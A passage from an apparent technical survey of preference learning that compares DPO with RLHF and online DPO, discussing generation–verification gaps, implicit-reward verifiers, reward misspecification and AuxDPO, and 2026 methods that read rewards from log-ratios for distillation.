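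Online training may do better because samples from the current policy are valuable in themselves. Swamy and colleagues reply with the information argument, and add that one could in principle compute the optimal policy from the reward model without sampling. This reply is weak because real training can't do that computation and may benefit from samples that an ideal learner wouldn't need.

Another possible explanation is Song and colleagues' coverage result, which shows that offline methods can't reliably keep the policy near the reference. But adding a KL penalty to DPO doesn't close the whole gap with online training, and methods without a reference policy can also perform well. Swamy and colleagues also point out that their online and offline runs used the same regulariser. This last point is less convincing, because the same loss can restrain a policy better when the pairs consist of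 responses the policy is likely to write.

Xu and colleagues had suggested that offline training is a harder optimisation problem. In a refined version of this hypothesis, redundant samples reduce the computation needed, much as extra digits make a sudoku easier even when its solution is already unique. If so, more redundant samples should help further. Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of prompts for online DPO, but win rates rose only from 56.1 to 56.6 for the smaller model and from 60.8 to 61.2 for the larger. Adding prompts had therefore stopped helping, though the first set of samples may still have helped.

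Swamy and colleagues also considered whether explicit reward models make better use of varied data. The human comparisons covered summaries from many different models, so they built a narrower dataset from the fine-tuned model's own summaries and had GPT-4o choose the winners. Offline DPO scored 56.8, online DPO from the fine-tuned model 58.8, and online DPO after offline DPO 65.2. They stress the last increase. But the advantage of online over offline DPO from the same starting point fell from 6.4 points with the human comparisons to 2.0 with the narrower dataset, which suggests that a good part of the original gap came from which models wrote the summaries.

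The remaining explanation is that explicit rewards generalise better. Swamy and colleagues found that explicit rewards did best on held-out human comparisons, followed by log-probabilities without a reference model, and then DPO's implicit rewards. The order was the same when they used each reward to pick the best of many samples. They accept this finding but argue that it doesn't explain why rewards with the same data and starting model generalise differently. The training settings may account for part of the difference, because the explicit rewards had ten times the learning rate of the other two.

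### Simple rewards and complicated policies

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a response is often easier than writing one, a difference they call a generation–verification gap. In a maze, for example, a reward function only has to check that a path reached the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to give the right direction in every cell. A few comparisons between successful and failed paths might be enough to learn the reward, but would leave the policy undetermined in most of the maze.

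Under the soft-Q reading from 2024, the right logits for text already contain the result of planning backwards from the reward. DPO has to learn that result directly from comparisons, while RLHF can learn the reward first and then use reinforcement learning to do the planning. Ng and Russell made a similar case for inverse reinforcement learning over copying behaviour.

Swamy and colleagues' argument assumed that there are far fewer candidate rewards than candidate policies. This doesn't hold when the reward model is as large as the policy, so they turn to how neural networks learn. Large networks trained by gradient descent often need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones. If so, the first stage finds a simple reward, and the second finds a policy that is optimal for it. Together they search only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO searches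 all policies.

If reinforcement learning finds the exact optimum, RLHF returns the maximum-likelihood policy within this smaller set (their Theorem 3.1). The proof applies the earlier equivalence to a restricted class of rewards but doesn't show that trained reward models are simple, so that part of the hypothesis depends on experiments.

### Tests of the hypothesis

If judging summaries is easier than writing them, a small reward model should be enough for a large policy. Swamy and colleagues used reward models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to choose among up to 25 summaries, and the results differed little. A larger policy improved the results. Both findings fit the hypothesis, but noise in the human labels could also have kept the larger reward models from doing better.

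The hypothesis also predicts that online training won't help when judging is as hard as writing, as with two-word summaries, which require almost no planning. On these, an online round after offline DPO raised the smaller model's win rate only from 21.9 to 23.2, compared with 49.7 to 59.3 on full summaries. However, the policy sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which makes its outputs very similar. Twenty-five two-word summaries of one post probably included many duplicates, so the reward model had few distinct summaries to choose between.

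In a second test, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary that the models can't see. Scoring summaries perfectly would require the reference, and anyone who had it could produce the optimal summary by copying it. Online DPO didn't help here either. It scored 0.352, against 0.354 for offline DPO and 0.358 for a second offline pass. But a reward model that can't see the reference will score summaries inaccurately, and every explanation of the gap predicts that an inaccurate reward model won't help much.

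With unlimited comparisons, DPO would learn the right policy everywhere, and the gap between online and offline DPO should vanish. In the March 2025 version, online DPO led by a roughly constant 10 to 12 points as the dataset grew. Swamy and colleagues infer that learning the policy directly would take far more data than they had. That is possible, but the claim would have stronger support if the gap had started to close.

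### An implicit reward that verifies but can't generate

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy and colleagues also use the hypothesis to explain why implicit rewards are less accurate on held-out comparisons. They argue that an implicit reward has to learn something as complicated as a generator. Razin and colleagues dispute this.

They define a verifier with margin δ as a reward that scores every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one. Their Theorem 1 states that an implicit reward can be such a verifier even if its policy satisfies

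π(correct|x) ≤ π_ref(correct|x) × exp(δ/β)

To see why, suppose we multiply the reference probability of every correct response by exp(δ/β), leave the others unchanged, and renormalise. The implicit rewards of correct and incorrect responses then differ by exactly δ. Renormalising can only lower the probabilities, so the bound holds.

With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. If the reference model solves a problem once in 10¹² attempts, the new policy solves it about once in 45 million. Its implicit reward ranks every answer correctly, but in practice the policy never produces a correct one. This policy is also the exact RLHF optimum for a reward of 1 for correct responses and 0 for the rest, so a perfect explicit verifier and perfect reinforcement learning would do no better under the same penalty.

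Razin and colleagues tested the claim on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy, but no efficient general method for finding one is known. Each prompt described a graph with such a cycle, and each of the two responses listed the graph's vertices in some order. Only the preferred response formed a Hamiltonian cycle. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward from Pythia-1B.

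| | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Accuracy on test pairs | 0.980 | 0.993 |
| Correct cycles generated | – | 0 |

The model failed to produce a correct cycle even for the training graphs, which refutes the idea that an implicit reward must learn to generate in order to verify. The evidence is limited to one small model and one artificial task. The task may also suit implicit rewards, because an order of vertices is a cycle if every consecutive pair is connected, so a model can detect errors by giving a low probability to any vertex that isn't connected to the one before it. Judging a summary may not break down into local checks like these.

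### Where the two accounts disagree

The two papers mostly answer different questions. Swamy and colleagues ask how many comparisons it takes to find a good policy. Razin and colleagues ask what an implicit reward can represent, and show one case in which a model learned it. A DPO model that ranks answers perfectly but can't write a good one is consistent with both papers, and illustrates why a further stage of training might help. *Understanding The Performance Gap In Preference Learning* (2025) makes a related distinction between a gap that remains under exact optimisation and one that comes from limited samples.

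Razin and colleagues also use "generation" differently from Swamy and colleagues. Razin and colleagues call a model an efficient generator if its chance of answering correctly falls no faster than polynomially as the prompt gets longer. Swamy and colleagues consider the policy's complexity as a function, which can be high or low whether or not the policy succeeds.

The averaging identity from the section on step scores shows how the second kind of difficulty depends on the reference model. For the policy constructed above, a prefix's score depends only on the reference model's chances of finishing correctly from that prefix and from the prompt.

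| Chance of finishing correctly from the prefix | Score if the chance from the prompt is 10⁻¹² | Score if the chance from the prompt is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.00 | −0.77 |
| 0.0001 | 0.12 | −0.65 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | −0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.23 |

If the reference model has almost no chance of succeeding, the score stays near zero until most of the difficult choices are over, so the implicit reward depends little on predicting how the response will turn out. If the reference model succeeds one time in ten, an early token that cuts its chances to one in a hundred should already lower the score by 0.23, and the model has to predict the outcome from that point. A reward that only needs to rank pairs can be less exact, but Swamy and colleagues' argument looks stronger for summaries, which the reference model can already write tolerably well, than for Hamiltonian cycles.

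Swamy and colleagues disagree with Razin and colleagues about why implicit rewards are less accurate on held-out comparisons. Swamy and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of generation, and Razin and colleagues to sensitivity to particular words. The Hamiltonian test favours the second view, but it gives accuracy at only one dataset size, so it can't show whether an implicit reward needs more comparisons than an explicit one to reach nearly 100%.

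An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by varying the difficulty of finding a route independently of the wording. It would use graphs with the same numbers of vertices and edges, so that checking a route stays equally hard. In some graphs, a route that always moves to an unvisited neighbour should usually work, and in others it should usually reach a dead end. The reference model should succeed at least occasionally on both kinds of graph. Researchers would then train both kinds of reward on increasing numbers of comparisons and test them with familiar and unfamiliar vertex names. If Swamy and colleagues are right, the number of comparisons needed will grow more for the implicit reward than for the explicit one as dead ends become more common, even with familiar names. If Razin and colleagues are right, the implicit reward will do worse than the explicit one mainly when the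 names change.

The same experiment could test the claim about policies if both rewards label the same new samples, as in the comparison suggested earlier for DICE. The important cases are those where the two rewards are equally accurate. If training on either set of labels improves on offline DPO by the same amount in those cases, the benefit doesn't require a separate reward model.

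## 2025: what is inferred when the model cannot express the true reward

The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can be any distribution over responses, and the argument that DPO and RLHF share an optimum makes much the same assumption. A real language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it can express only a small fraction of these distributions, and therefore of the possible implicit rewards. If the annotators' true reward is not among those it can express, the model is misspecified. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, worked out which reward DPO infers in that case.

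### The nearest reward the model can express

Let p* be the true probability that annotators prefer y to y′, let p_r be the probability that a reward r predicts, and let n(y,y′) be the number of times annotators compared the two responses. As the comparisons accumulate, the DPO loss approaches

−Σ n(y,y′) [ p* log p_r + (1 − p*) log(1 − p_r) ]

Each bracket, with its minus sign, equals the KL divergence of p_r from p* plus the entropy of p*. Training can't change the entropy, so DPO picks the expressible reward that minimises

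Σ n(y,y′) KL(p*‖p_r)

This is a projection of the true reward onto the set of rewards the model can express. If the true reward is in the set, every divergence can be zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise the model must fit some pairs badly, and the counts determine which ones.

Better data would fix the problems caused by one-sided labels and missing comparisons. When the model cannot express the true reward, DPO can learn a wrong reward even from unlimited labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Adding more comparisons in the same proportions only brings DPO closer to that wrong reward.

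### Three responses and one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues give an example in which DPO makes the policy worse than it was before training. Three responses have rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, respectively. Training starts at θ = 0, where all three responses are equally likely and the expected reward is 2.

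The implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0, up to a constant. Whatever θ is, one of the first two responses scores above the third and the other scores equally far below it. Annotators prefer both of them to the third, which this model can't express. Writing u for βθ, each pair calls for a different value:

| Pair | True reward gap | Gap the model can express | Value of u that fits the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
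| First minus third | 1 | u | 1 |
| First minus second | −1 | 2u | −0.5 |
| Second minus third | 2 | −u | −2 |

Suppose almost all the comparisons are between the first and third responses. DPO then sets u close to 1, which at β = 5 means θ = 0.2. The probabilities become 0.40, 0.27 and 0.33, and the expected reward falls to 1.94. The second response, which is the best, loses the most probability, although annotators rarely compared it with anything and preferred it when they did. Because the model has only one parameter, raising the first response above the third to fit the data also lowers the second.

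RLHF with an accurate reward model instead maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty over the same one-parameter policies. Let T be 1, −1 and 0 for the three responses. The derivative of the objective is

dJ/dθ = Cov(r,T) − βθ Var(T)

with the covariance and variance taken under the current policy. At the uniform start they are −1/3 and 2/3, so the optimum is near θ = −1/(2β), or −0.1, where the expected reward is 2.03. Solving the equation exactly gives θ = −0.11 and 2.04. The comparison counts don't appear, because a reward model that can express the true reward will recover it from any mixture of pairs, provided that there are enough of each.

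The next table shows how far the counts control DPO at β = 5.

| Comparisons | θ | Expected reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost all first–third | 0.200 | 1.94 | 1.87 |
| Ten first–third for each of the other pairs | 0.080 | 1.97 | 1.96 |
| Equal numbers | −0.085 | 2.03 | 2.02 |
| Almost all first–second | −0.100 | 2.03 | 2.02 |
| Almost all second–third | −0.400 | 2.16 | 1.90 |
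| RLHF, any mixture | −0.111 | 2.04 | 2.02 |

DPO moves the policy in the wrong direction once annotators compare the first and third responses more than about 3.6 times as often as each of the other pairs. When they compare mainly the second and third, it moves the policy in the right direction but too far. The expected reward is then the highest in the table, but the penalised objective is below the untrained policy's 2.00.

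Gopalan and colleagues ran the ten-to-one mixture numerically, and the expected reward fell by 0.10. Their results match β = 1. IPO also moved in the wrong direction, lowering the expected reward by 0.03. Its bounded targets prevent infinite reward gaps, but they don't help a model that can't express the correct gaps.

In practice nobody knows the true reward, so a developer can't check whether the mixture of pairs is safe. Gopalan (2025) makes this point in a talk about the result, *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, and describes the failures as hard to anticipate.

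### Where the pairs come from

The example relies on some pairs of responses being compared much more often than others. Gopalan and colleagues present it as evidence that DPO can miss the optimal policy even with global coverage, which holds here because the reference model gives every response a probability of one third. But Song and colleagues' coverage results assume that the compared responses come from the reference model. A uniform reference model would produce equal numbers of each pair, and DPO would then move in the right direction.

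Limited model capacity alone does not make RLHF and DPO differ. When reward gaps are small, KL(p*‖p_r) is approximately one eighth of the squared error in the gap. If both responses in every pair come from the reference model, the weighted sum of these squared errors is proportional to the variance of r* − r̂ under that model. Minimising this variance is a linear regression, and for a large β its solution is the same small step that RLHF takes. For the methods to differ, either the pairs must come from a source other than the reference model, as they do in many public datasets, or the reward gaps must be large.

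Large reward gaps matter because the logistic function flattens. Annotators choose the better response almost every time whether the gap is 5 or 20, so the DPO loss hardly distinguishes the two gaps, while the expected reward counts the difference in full. Suppose three responses have rewards 20, 1 and 0, and the policy gives them probabilities proportional to e^0.2θ, e^−θ and e^θ. With equal numbers of every pair and β = 1, DPO sets θ to −0.17, which lowers the expected reward from 7.00 at θ = 0 to 6.84, whereas RLHF would make θ positive.

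### AuxDPO

The proposed repair, AuxDPO, starts from the fact that many rewards lead RLHF to the same restricted policy. In the example with rewards 2, 3 and 1, the large-β solution depends only on the gap between the first and second responses' rewards. Adding any amount to the third reward, or an equal amount to each of the first two, leaves θ unchanged.

AuxDPO gives each response in the training data an extra number δ, which it adds to the implicit reward inside the DPO loss. The offsets may make only the kinds of change that RLHF would ignore:

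Σ π_ref(y|x) δ(x,y) ∇ log π_ref(y|x) = 0

where the sum also averages over prompts. In the example this forces the first two responses to have the same offset and leaves the third free. Setting u = −0.5 and making the shared offset 1.5 higher than the third response's now fits all three gaps exactly. The comparison counts no longer matter, and θ is −0.1 at β = 5, close to the RLHF optimum.

The guarantee is local because the constraint, which uses gradients at the reference model, describes RLHF accurately only when β is large enough to keep the policy near that model. At β = 1, AuxDPO moves θ in the right direction, to −0.5, and raises the expected reward to 2.20. The exact optimum is close to θ = −1, with an expected reward of 2.42, so AuxDPO gets less than half of the available gain. Yang and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, used a β of 0.1.

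Applying the constraint to a language model is also harder than the theory suggests. In the theory there are more possible responses than parameters, so many non-zero offsets satisfy the constraint. In practice, a training set has hundreds of thousands of responses and the model has billions of parameters, so the gradients are likely to be linearly independent. If they are, only all-zero offsets satisfy the constraint exactly, and AuxDPO becomes DPO. To avoid this, Gopalan and colleagues penalise violations batch by batch and add a term that stops the offsets from vanishing. It is unclear how much of the geometric argument still holds after this change.

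The results were still good. Llama-3.1-8B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question, after training on either comparisons built from MMLU-Pro questions or UltraFeedback's chat comparisons.

| Method | Trained on MMLU-Pro comparisons | Trained on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4 | 25.4 |
| DPO | 46.6 | 27.1 |
| IPO | 47.2 | 31.7 |
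| DPOP | 48.3 | 32.6 |
| AuxDPO | 52.0 | 39.3 |

DPOP is a version of DPO with a penalty that keeps the chosen responses likely. AuxDPO also ranked held-out pairs more accurately than DPO with all three models that Gopalan and colleagues tested, although IPO beat AuxDPO in one case.

These gains don't establish that misspecification was the problem. None of the comparisons includes RLHF, so they can't show whether AuxDPO moved the policy towards the RLHF solution. An experiment that restricted training to part of the network is more informative, because misspecification should matter more when fewer parameters can change. AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO when only the last layer or a small adapter was trainable, which fits the theory. It also often did better when the whole network was trainable.

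### Which method wins depends on what is too small

Gopalan and colleagues compare DPO with RLHF on the assumption that RLHF's reward model is correct, but reward models have finite capacity too. *Understanding The Performance Gap In Preference Learning*, by Shi and colleagues, drops that assumption and considers every combination of correct and misspecified reward models and policies, with unlimited data and exact optimisation.

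Their results are general, but the three-response example illustrates them. The table keeps β = 5 and the lopsided counts. A "full" model can express anything, and a "limited" model is restricted to the one-parameter family. For an explicit reward model, that restriction means rewards of u, −u and 0.

| Reward model | Policy | Expected reward, RLHF | Expected reward, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 2.13 | 2.13 |
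| Full | Limited | 2.04 | 1.94 |
| Limited | Full | 1.94 | 2.13 |
| Limited | Limited | 1.94 | 1.94 |

With a full reward model and a limited policy, RLHF finds the best policy available and DPO may not. If only the reward model is limited, DPO does better. Fitting an explicit reward model is the same kind of projection, weighted by the same counts, so a limited reward model also ends up at u = 1. The second stage then maximises the wrong reward and makes the best response less likely. DPO doesn't use the limited reward model, so it reaches the optimum.

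When the reward model and the policy are limited in the same way, RLHF and DPO make the same mistake. This follows from the matching-classes argument, which holds whether or not the classes can express the true reward. When the two are limited in different ways, Shi and colleagues prove that either method can produce the better policy, even if one class contains everything the other can express. A larger class can fit the comparisons better and still produce a worse policy, because fitting comparisons and earning reward are different objectives.

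They also show that online DPO can beat both methods when the two classes match, because new samples change the weights in the projection. In the three-response example, a nearly uniform policy would generate roughly equal numbers of each pair, which would raise the expected reward from 1.94 to about 2.03. But this version assumes that every new pair is labeled according to the true preferences. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, a reward model supplied the labels, and a limited reward model would pass on its errors.

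New samples don't always help, even with true labels. Shi and colleagues construct a case with a full reward model and a limited policy in which online DPO does no better than offline DPO, and worse than RLHF. They use a sampler designed to make the online DPO loss approximate the RLHF objective. The approximation worsens as rewards grow, for much the same reason as in the example with a reward of 20.

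They tested the predictions with GPT-2-Large, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. To limit the policy, they froze the first half of its layers. To limit the reward model, they trained only its output layer and last block. RLHF beat online DPO when only the policy was limited, and lost when only the reward model was. It also lost when both were limited, which they attribute to a particularly weak reward model. These results fit the theory, but if online DPO received labels from the true reward while RLHF had to rely on a weak estimate of it, the setup partly explains why RLHF lost when only the reward model was limited.

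Published comparisons are harder to assign to a row of the table. Shi and colleagues cite the original film-review experiment as a case in which DPO beat PPO because the reward model was weak. But DPO also beat PPO when PPO used the classifier's own scores as its reward, so a weak reward model can't be the whole explanation.

### Errors that both methods share

Shi and colleagues expect limited policies to be the more common problem because a policy has to represent something more complicated than the reward, as Swamy and colleagues also argued. This argument is reasonable when the policy and reward model are the same size, but InstructGPT, which Shi and colleagues mention, paired a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a policy of 175 billion.

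RLHF and DPO can also fail when the Bradley–Terry assumptions are wrong, and a larger network won't fix that. In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues note that many RLHF algorithms are highly sensitive to errors in the preference model, the reference policy or the reward. They propose a method that remains consistent if either the preference model or the reference policy is correct.

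Some bad results occur even without misspecification. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) consider a reference model that is already optimal on some prompts and poor on others. They prove, under mild assumptions, that if DPO, IPO or a similar loss improves the policy on the poor prompts, it must also move the policy away from the optimum on the prompts where the reference model was already optimal. The optimum can be any policy that gives every response some probability. The result doesn't depend on limited capacity, and an explicit reward model wouldn't remove the problem, because RLHF with unrestricted policies has the same solution as DPO.

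### Learning a sparse reward from few comparisons

Even if both models can express the true reward, one may need more comparisons to learn it. Shi and colleagues study a task with two-token responses, in which each first token has d numerical features and only k of them affect its reward. Reward-model training can exploit this sparsity by searching for a solution in which most weights are zero. DPO has to learn the first token's Q-value, which includes the soft value of what may follow. That value can depend on all d features, so the Q-value may not be sparse. The value of later tokens is also why the first tokens in the two-token tree from the section on soft Q-functions had non-zero scores even though they earned no reward.

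They prove that when only k of d features matter, the reward model's average squared error in reward gaps after n comparisons shrinks at least as fast as k log(d)/n, while DPO's can't shrink faster than d/n. They cite evidence that an effective reward model may need 4.2 to 7.5% of its features. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, k log(d) is about 345, so RLHF would need roughly a third as many comparisons as DPO, ignoring constants that could change the ratio considerably.

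The theorem doesn't establish an advantage over DPO for a practical estimator. The faster rate applies to an estimator that limits the number of non-zero weights directly, which generally means searching through combinations of features. A practical alternative penalises the size of the weights, but its guarantee is only √(k log(d)/n). The lower bound for DPO applies once n exceeds roughly d², or a million comparisons in the example. At that point the practical estimator's guaranteed error is about 0.019, while DPO's error is on the order of 0.001. The guarantee is an upper bound, so the practical estimator may do much better. The analysis also fixes the second token's weights at their correct values and doesn't extend directly to longer responses.

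In experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, GPT-2-Large learned more accurate explicit rewards than implicit ones, especially from the smaller datasets. Shi and colleagues take this as support for the theorem. But they trained an ordinary reward model without searching for sparse weights, so its advantage must come from something else, such as the sensitivity to wording that Razin and colleagues described. Repeating the experiment with synthetic rewards, some that depend on a few features and others on many, would show whether sparsity matters.

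## 2026: reading a reward from the difference between two models

DPO infers a reward by fitting a model to comparisons. Several methods from 2026 skip the fitting and compute a reward from two models that already exist. Suppose reinforcement learning under a KL penalty turned one model into another and reached the optimum for a reward r. The formula behind DPO then gives

log( π_after(y|x) / π_before(y|x) ) = r(x,y)/β − log Z(x)

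Anyone with both models can therefore score any response, up to an unknown scale and a constant for each prompt. Most of these methods use the scores in on-policy distillation, where a teacher scores the student's own responses.

### Distillation as reinforcement learning

On-policy distillation minimises the reverse KL divergence from the student to the teacher π_T ("reverse" because the average is over the student's responses instead of the teacher's):

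KL(π_θ‖π_T) = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) [ log π_θ(y|x) − log π_T(y|x) ]

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, add and subtract the log-probability of a third model, π_ref:

−KL(π_θ‖π_T) = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) log( π_T(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) − KL(π_θ‖π_ref)

The right side is the KL-regularized RLHF objective with β = 1 and the log-ratio as the reward, so distilling a teacher is the same problem as maximising that reward under the KL penalty.

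The third model cancels, so the identity holds for any reference that gives every response some probability, and we can't use it to determine which reward produced the teacher. In the three-response example, A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 2, and the teacher gives them probabilities 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. With the original reference model, the log-ratios are 1 apart, like the rewards that produced the teacher. With a uniform reference, C scores 0.59 above B, and B scores 0.49 above A, so the spacing no longer matches those rewards, even though both sets of scores lead the student to the same policy.

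The choice of reference starts to matter when the reward has a weight λ other than one:

λ Σ_y π_θ(y|x) log( π_T(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) − KL(π_θ‖π_ref)

The student's optimal policy is now proportional to π_ref (π_T/π_ref)^λ. It lies between the reference and the teacher when λ is between 0 and 1, and beyond the teacher when λ is greater than 1. If the teacher was optimal for a reward r at penalty β, the student is optimal for r at β/λ. In the example, λ = 1.25 raises C's probability from 0.529 to 0.612 and the expected reward from 1.35 to 1.49. The student gets a higher expected reward than the teacher because it optimizes the same reward under a lighter penalty, much as in DICE's second round.

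In practice, each token's update usually uses that token's score and ignores later ones. This changes the optimum except at λ = 1, where a student that matches the teacher on every token also matches it on whole responses. In the two-token tree from the section on soft Q-functions, λ = 2 should raise the probability of starting with *a* from 0.607 to 0.790, but token-by-token updates raise it only to 0.704.

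Yang and colleagues tested extrapolation on Qwen3-4B. They trained one teacher with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and another on programming problems, then distilled each into a fresh copy of the starting model. The scores are averages over four mathematics and three programming benchmarks.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Teacher | 46.0 | 61.2 |
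| Student, ordinary distillation | 46.5 | 60.8 |
| Student, λ = 1.25 | 48.0 | 62.1 |

Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the mathematics teacher's score only to 46.9, while the extrapolated student needed 50 steps. At λ = 1.5, training could become unstable and scores could fall. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the student exploiting tokens with excessively large log-ratios.

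Extrapolation also helped with a reference that the theory doesn't support. When the teacher had 30 billion parameters and the reference was the student's own starting model, the log-ratio no longer compared one model before and after training. Extrapolation still beat ordinary distillation by 2.3 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter student and 2.7 points for a 4-billion one, more than the 1.5 points in the table. In a separate test with a smaller teacher, using the teacher's own starting model as the reference improved the results further. Since extrapolation can help without the right reference, a gain from it is weak evidence that the log-ratio is the training reward.

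The gain may not be robust either. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination*, tried this kind of extrapolation on four pairs of models, and the student ended up below its teacher every time. They attribute this to noise. If training scores only the token that the student happened to sample, the extra reward adds a variance term that grows with (λ − 1)² and doesn't generally vanish as the student approaches the teacher. This term is four times as large at λ = 1.5 as at 1.25. Averaging the scores over all the tokens the student might have chosen would remove this noise, so the noise is a flaw in the estimator more than in the reward. They propose extrapolating the model's hidden states instead, which did better on all four pairs.

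### Transferring a small model's training to a larger one

Reinforcement learning is expensive for large models because they must generate many responses. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, run it on a small model and then train a stronger student on the small model's log-ratio. Their method, Direct-OPD, maximises

Σ_y π_θ(y|x) log( π_T(y|x)/π_T0(y|x) ) − α KL(π_θ‖π_S)

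where π_T0 and π_T are the small model before and after reinforcement learning, π_S is the student before training, and α is the weight of the student's penalty. The reference in the reward now differs from the one in the penalty, so they don't cancel, and the student no longer aims to copy the teacher. The optimum is proportional to π_S (π_T/π_T0)^(1/α).

At α = 1, this is the formula behind proxy tuning, except that the result is stored in the student's weights instead of computed during generation. Direct-OPD scores each token only by its immediate log-ratio, so a student that fully optimised this score would learn roughly the same token-by-token policy as proxy tuning, including the weakness shown in the two-token tree.

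In the main test, the small model was R1-Distill-1.5B. Reinforcement learning had turned it into JustRL-1.5B, raising its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 28.5% to 51.3%.

| Student | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after | AIME 2025 before | AIME 2025 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 | 58.3 | 36.8 | 43.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 | 63.1 | 40.5 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 68.8 |

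Two of these students were already better than the small model. Ordinary distillation from JustRL-1.5B lowered R1-Distill-7B's score to about 50%, because the student also copied the teacher's weaknesses. The transfer for Qwen3-1.7B took about four hours on eight A100 GPUs.

Feng and colleagues also compared the method with direct reinforcement learning on R1-Distill-7B. Training the small model for 1,500 steps took about 160 hours, against 320 for the larger one. From 600 steps onwards, the transferred models were more accurate than the directly trained model after a similar elapsed time. Direct training is a stronger baseline than the untrained student, so this result makes a convincing practical case for the log-ratio, at least for mathematics.

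### Did training reach the optimum?

As earlier sections showed, every model is optimal for its own log-ratio, so one can always compute a reward that the training "instilled". It is the reward the developers used only if training reached the KL-regularized optimum. Some runs, such as PRIME's, have no KL penalty, so no value of β makes the formula describe their training objective.

Mathematics problems allow a precise test, because the reward is often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. At the optimum, training has multiplied the probability of every correct response to a given prompt by one factor and that of every wrong response by another. The log-ratio should therefore take only two values per prompt, 1/β apart, whatever the response's length or style. Any spread among the correct responses would come from something other than the training reward. A researcher could measure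 this spread by sampling responses from the small model and marking the answers.

Feng and colleagues' results suggest that the spread is substantial. A larger average log-ratio sometimes went with lower accuracy. Training on the first 6,000 tokens of each response moved the student further in the teacher's direction than training on the first 2,000, but gave lower accuracy (45.6% against 48.8%). Feng and colleagues suspect that the small models' scores become unreliable late in a long response, where the student's text no longer resembles anything those models would generate.

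The unknown scale is also a problem. The β of the original training run can't be determined from the two models, so no single value of α suits every pair. Feng and colleagues adjust α during training, raising it slightly when the student's likely tokens have a positive average score and lowering it when the average is negative. This keeps the student from simply maximising the log-ratio. There would be little reason to prevent that if the log-ratio were the true reward.

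### A teacher that has seen a demonstration

Self-distillation uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees extra text that the student doesn't, and training moves the student towards what the model would write if it saw that text. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use an expert's answer to the same question as the extra text. They call the method self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) and explicitly present it as inverse reinforcement learning.

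Their argument starts with a policy update that maximises an unknown reward while staying close to the current model, π_k. The log-ratio of the optimal next policy to π_k would reveal the reward, but nobody has that policy. They assume that the model with the demonstration c in its prompt approximates it, which gives

r(x,y,c) = log π(y|x,c) − log π_k(y|x)

Maximising this reward has the same gradient as reducing the reverse KL divergence to the teacher. No reinforcement learning produced the teacher here, so the reading depends entirely on the paper's In-Context Assumption.

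They tested two consequences of the assumption with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a tool-use task. First, the teacher should earn about as much reward as the optimal policy. The model solved 42% of examples without a demonstration and 100% with one, and its reasoning was valid in all 50 cases they read. This is good evidence that the teacher doesn't just copy the answer, although it had access to it.

Second, the teacher should be no further from the current model than the optimal policy is. They measured a KL divergence of 0.68 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) for the teacher and 1.26 for a model after supervised fine-tuning, but the assumption requires a comparison with the optimal policy. The closest policy that always succeeds is the current model restricted to its correct responses. Its divergence is −log p, where p is the current model's success rate on the question. If p averages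 42%, the average divergence must be at least −log 0.42, or 0.87 nats. The measured 0.68 is below this minimum, so the figures can't all describe complete, randomly sampled responses to the same questions. For example, the success rates may come from each model's single most likely response.

SDFT worked well as a training method. After learning about natural disasters in 2025, the model answered 89% of direct questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after supervised fine-tuning. On questions that relied on the new facts indirectly, it scored 98%, compared with 80%. It also kept more of its existing abilities. The advantage depended on the model's ability to learn from its prompt. On science questions, SDFT was worse than supervised fine-tuning for a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points better at 7 billion and seven at 14 billion.

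Two details weaken the IRL reading. Shenfeld and colleagues report that the forward KL divergence worked best in practice, while the derivation needs the reverse one. Both are minimized when the student matches the teacher, but they produce different updates, and different compromises when the student can't match it. Students also sometimes began their answers with phrases such as "Based on the text...", although they had no text. The demonstration had made the phrase more likely, so the log-ratio rewarded it, but the expert presumably didn't prefer it.

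The inferred reward is also unusually narrow. Ng and Russell wanted a reward that would carry over to new situations, but SDFT's reward for a question requires a demonstration for that same question. It can't score answers to a new question, so only the student's policy carries over.

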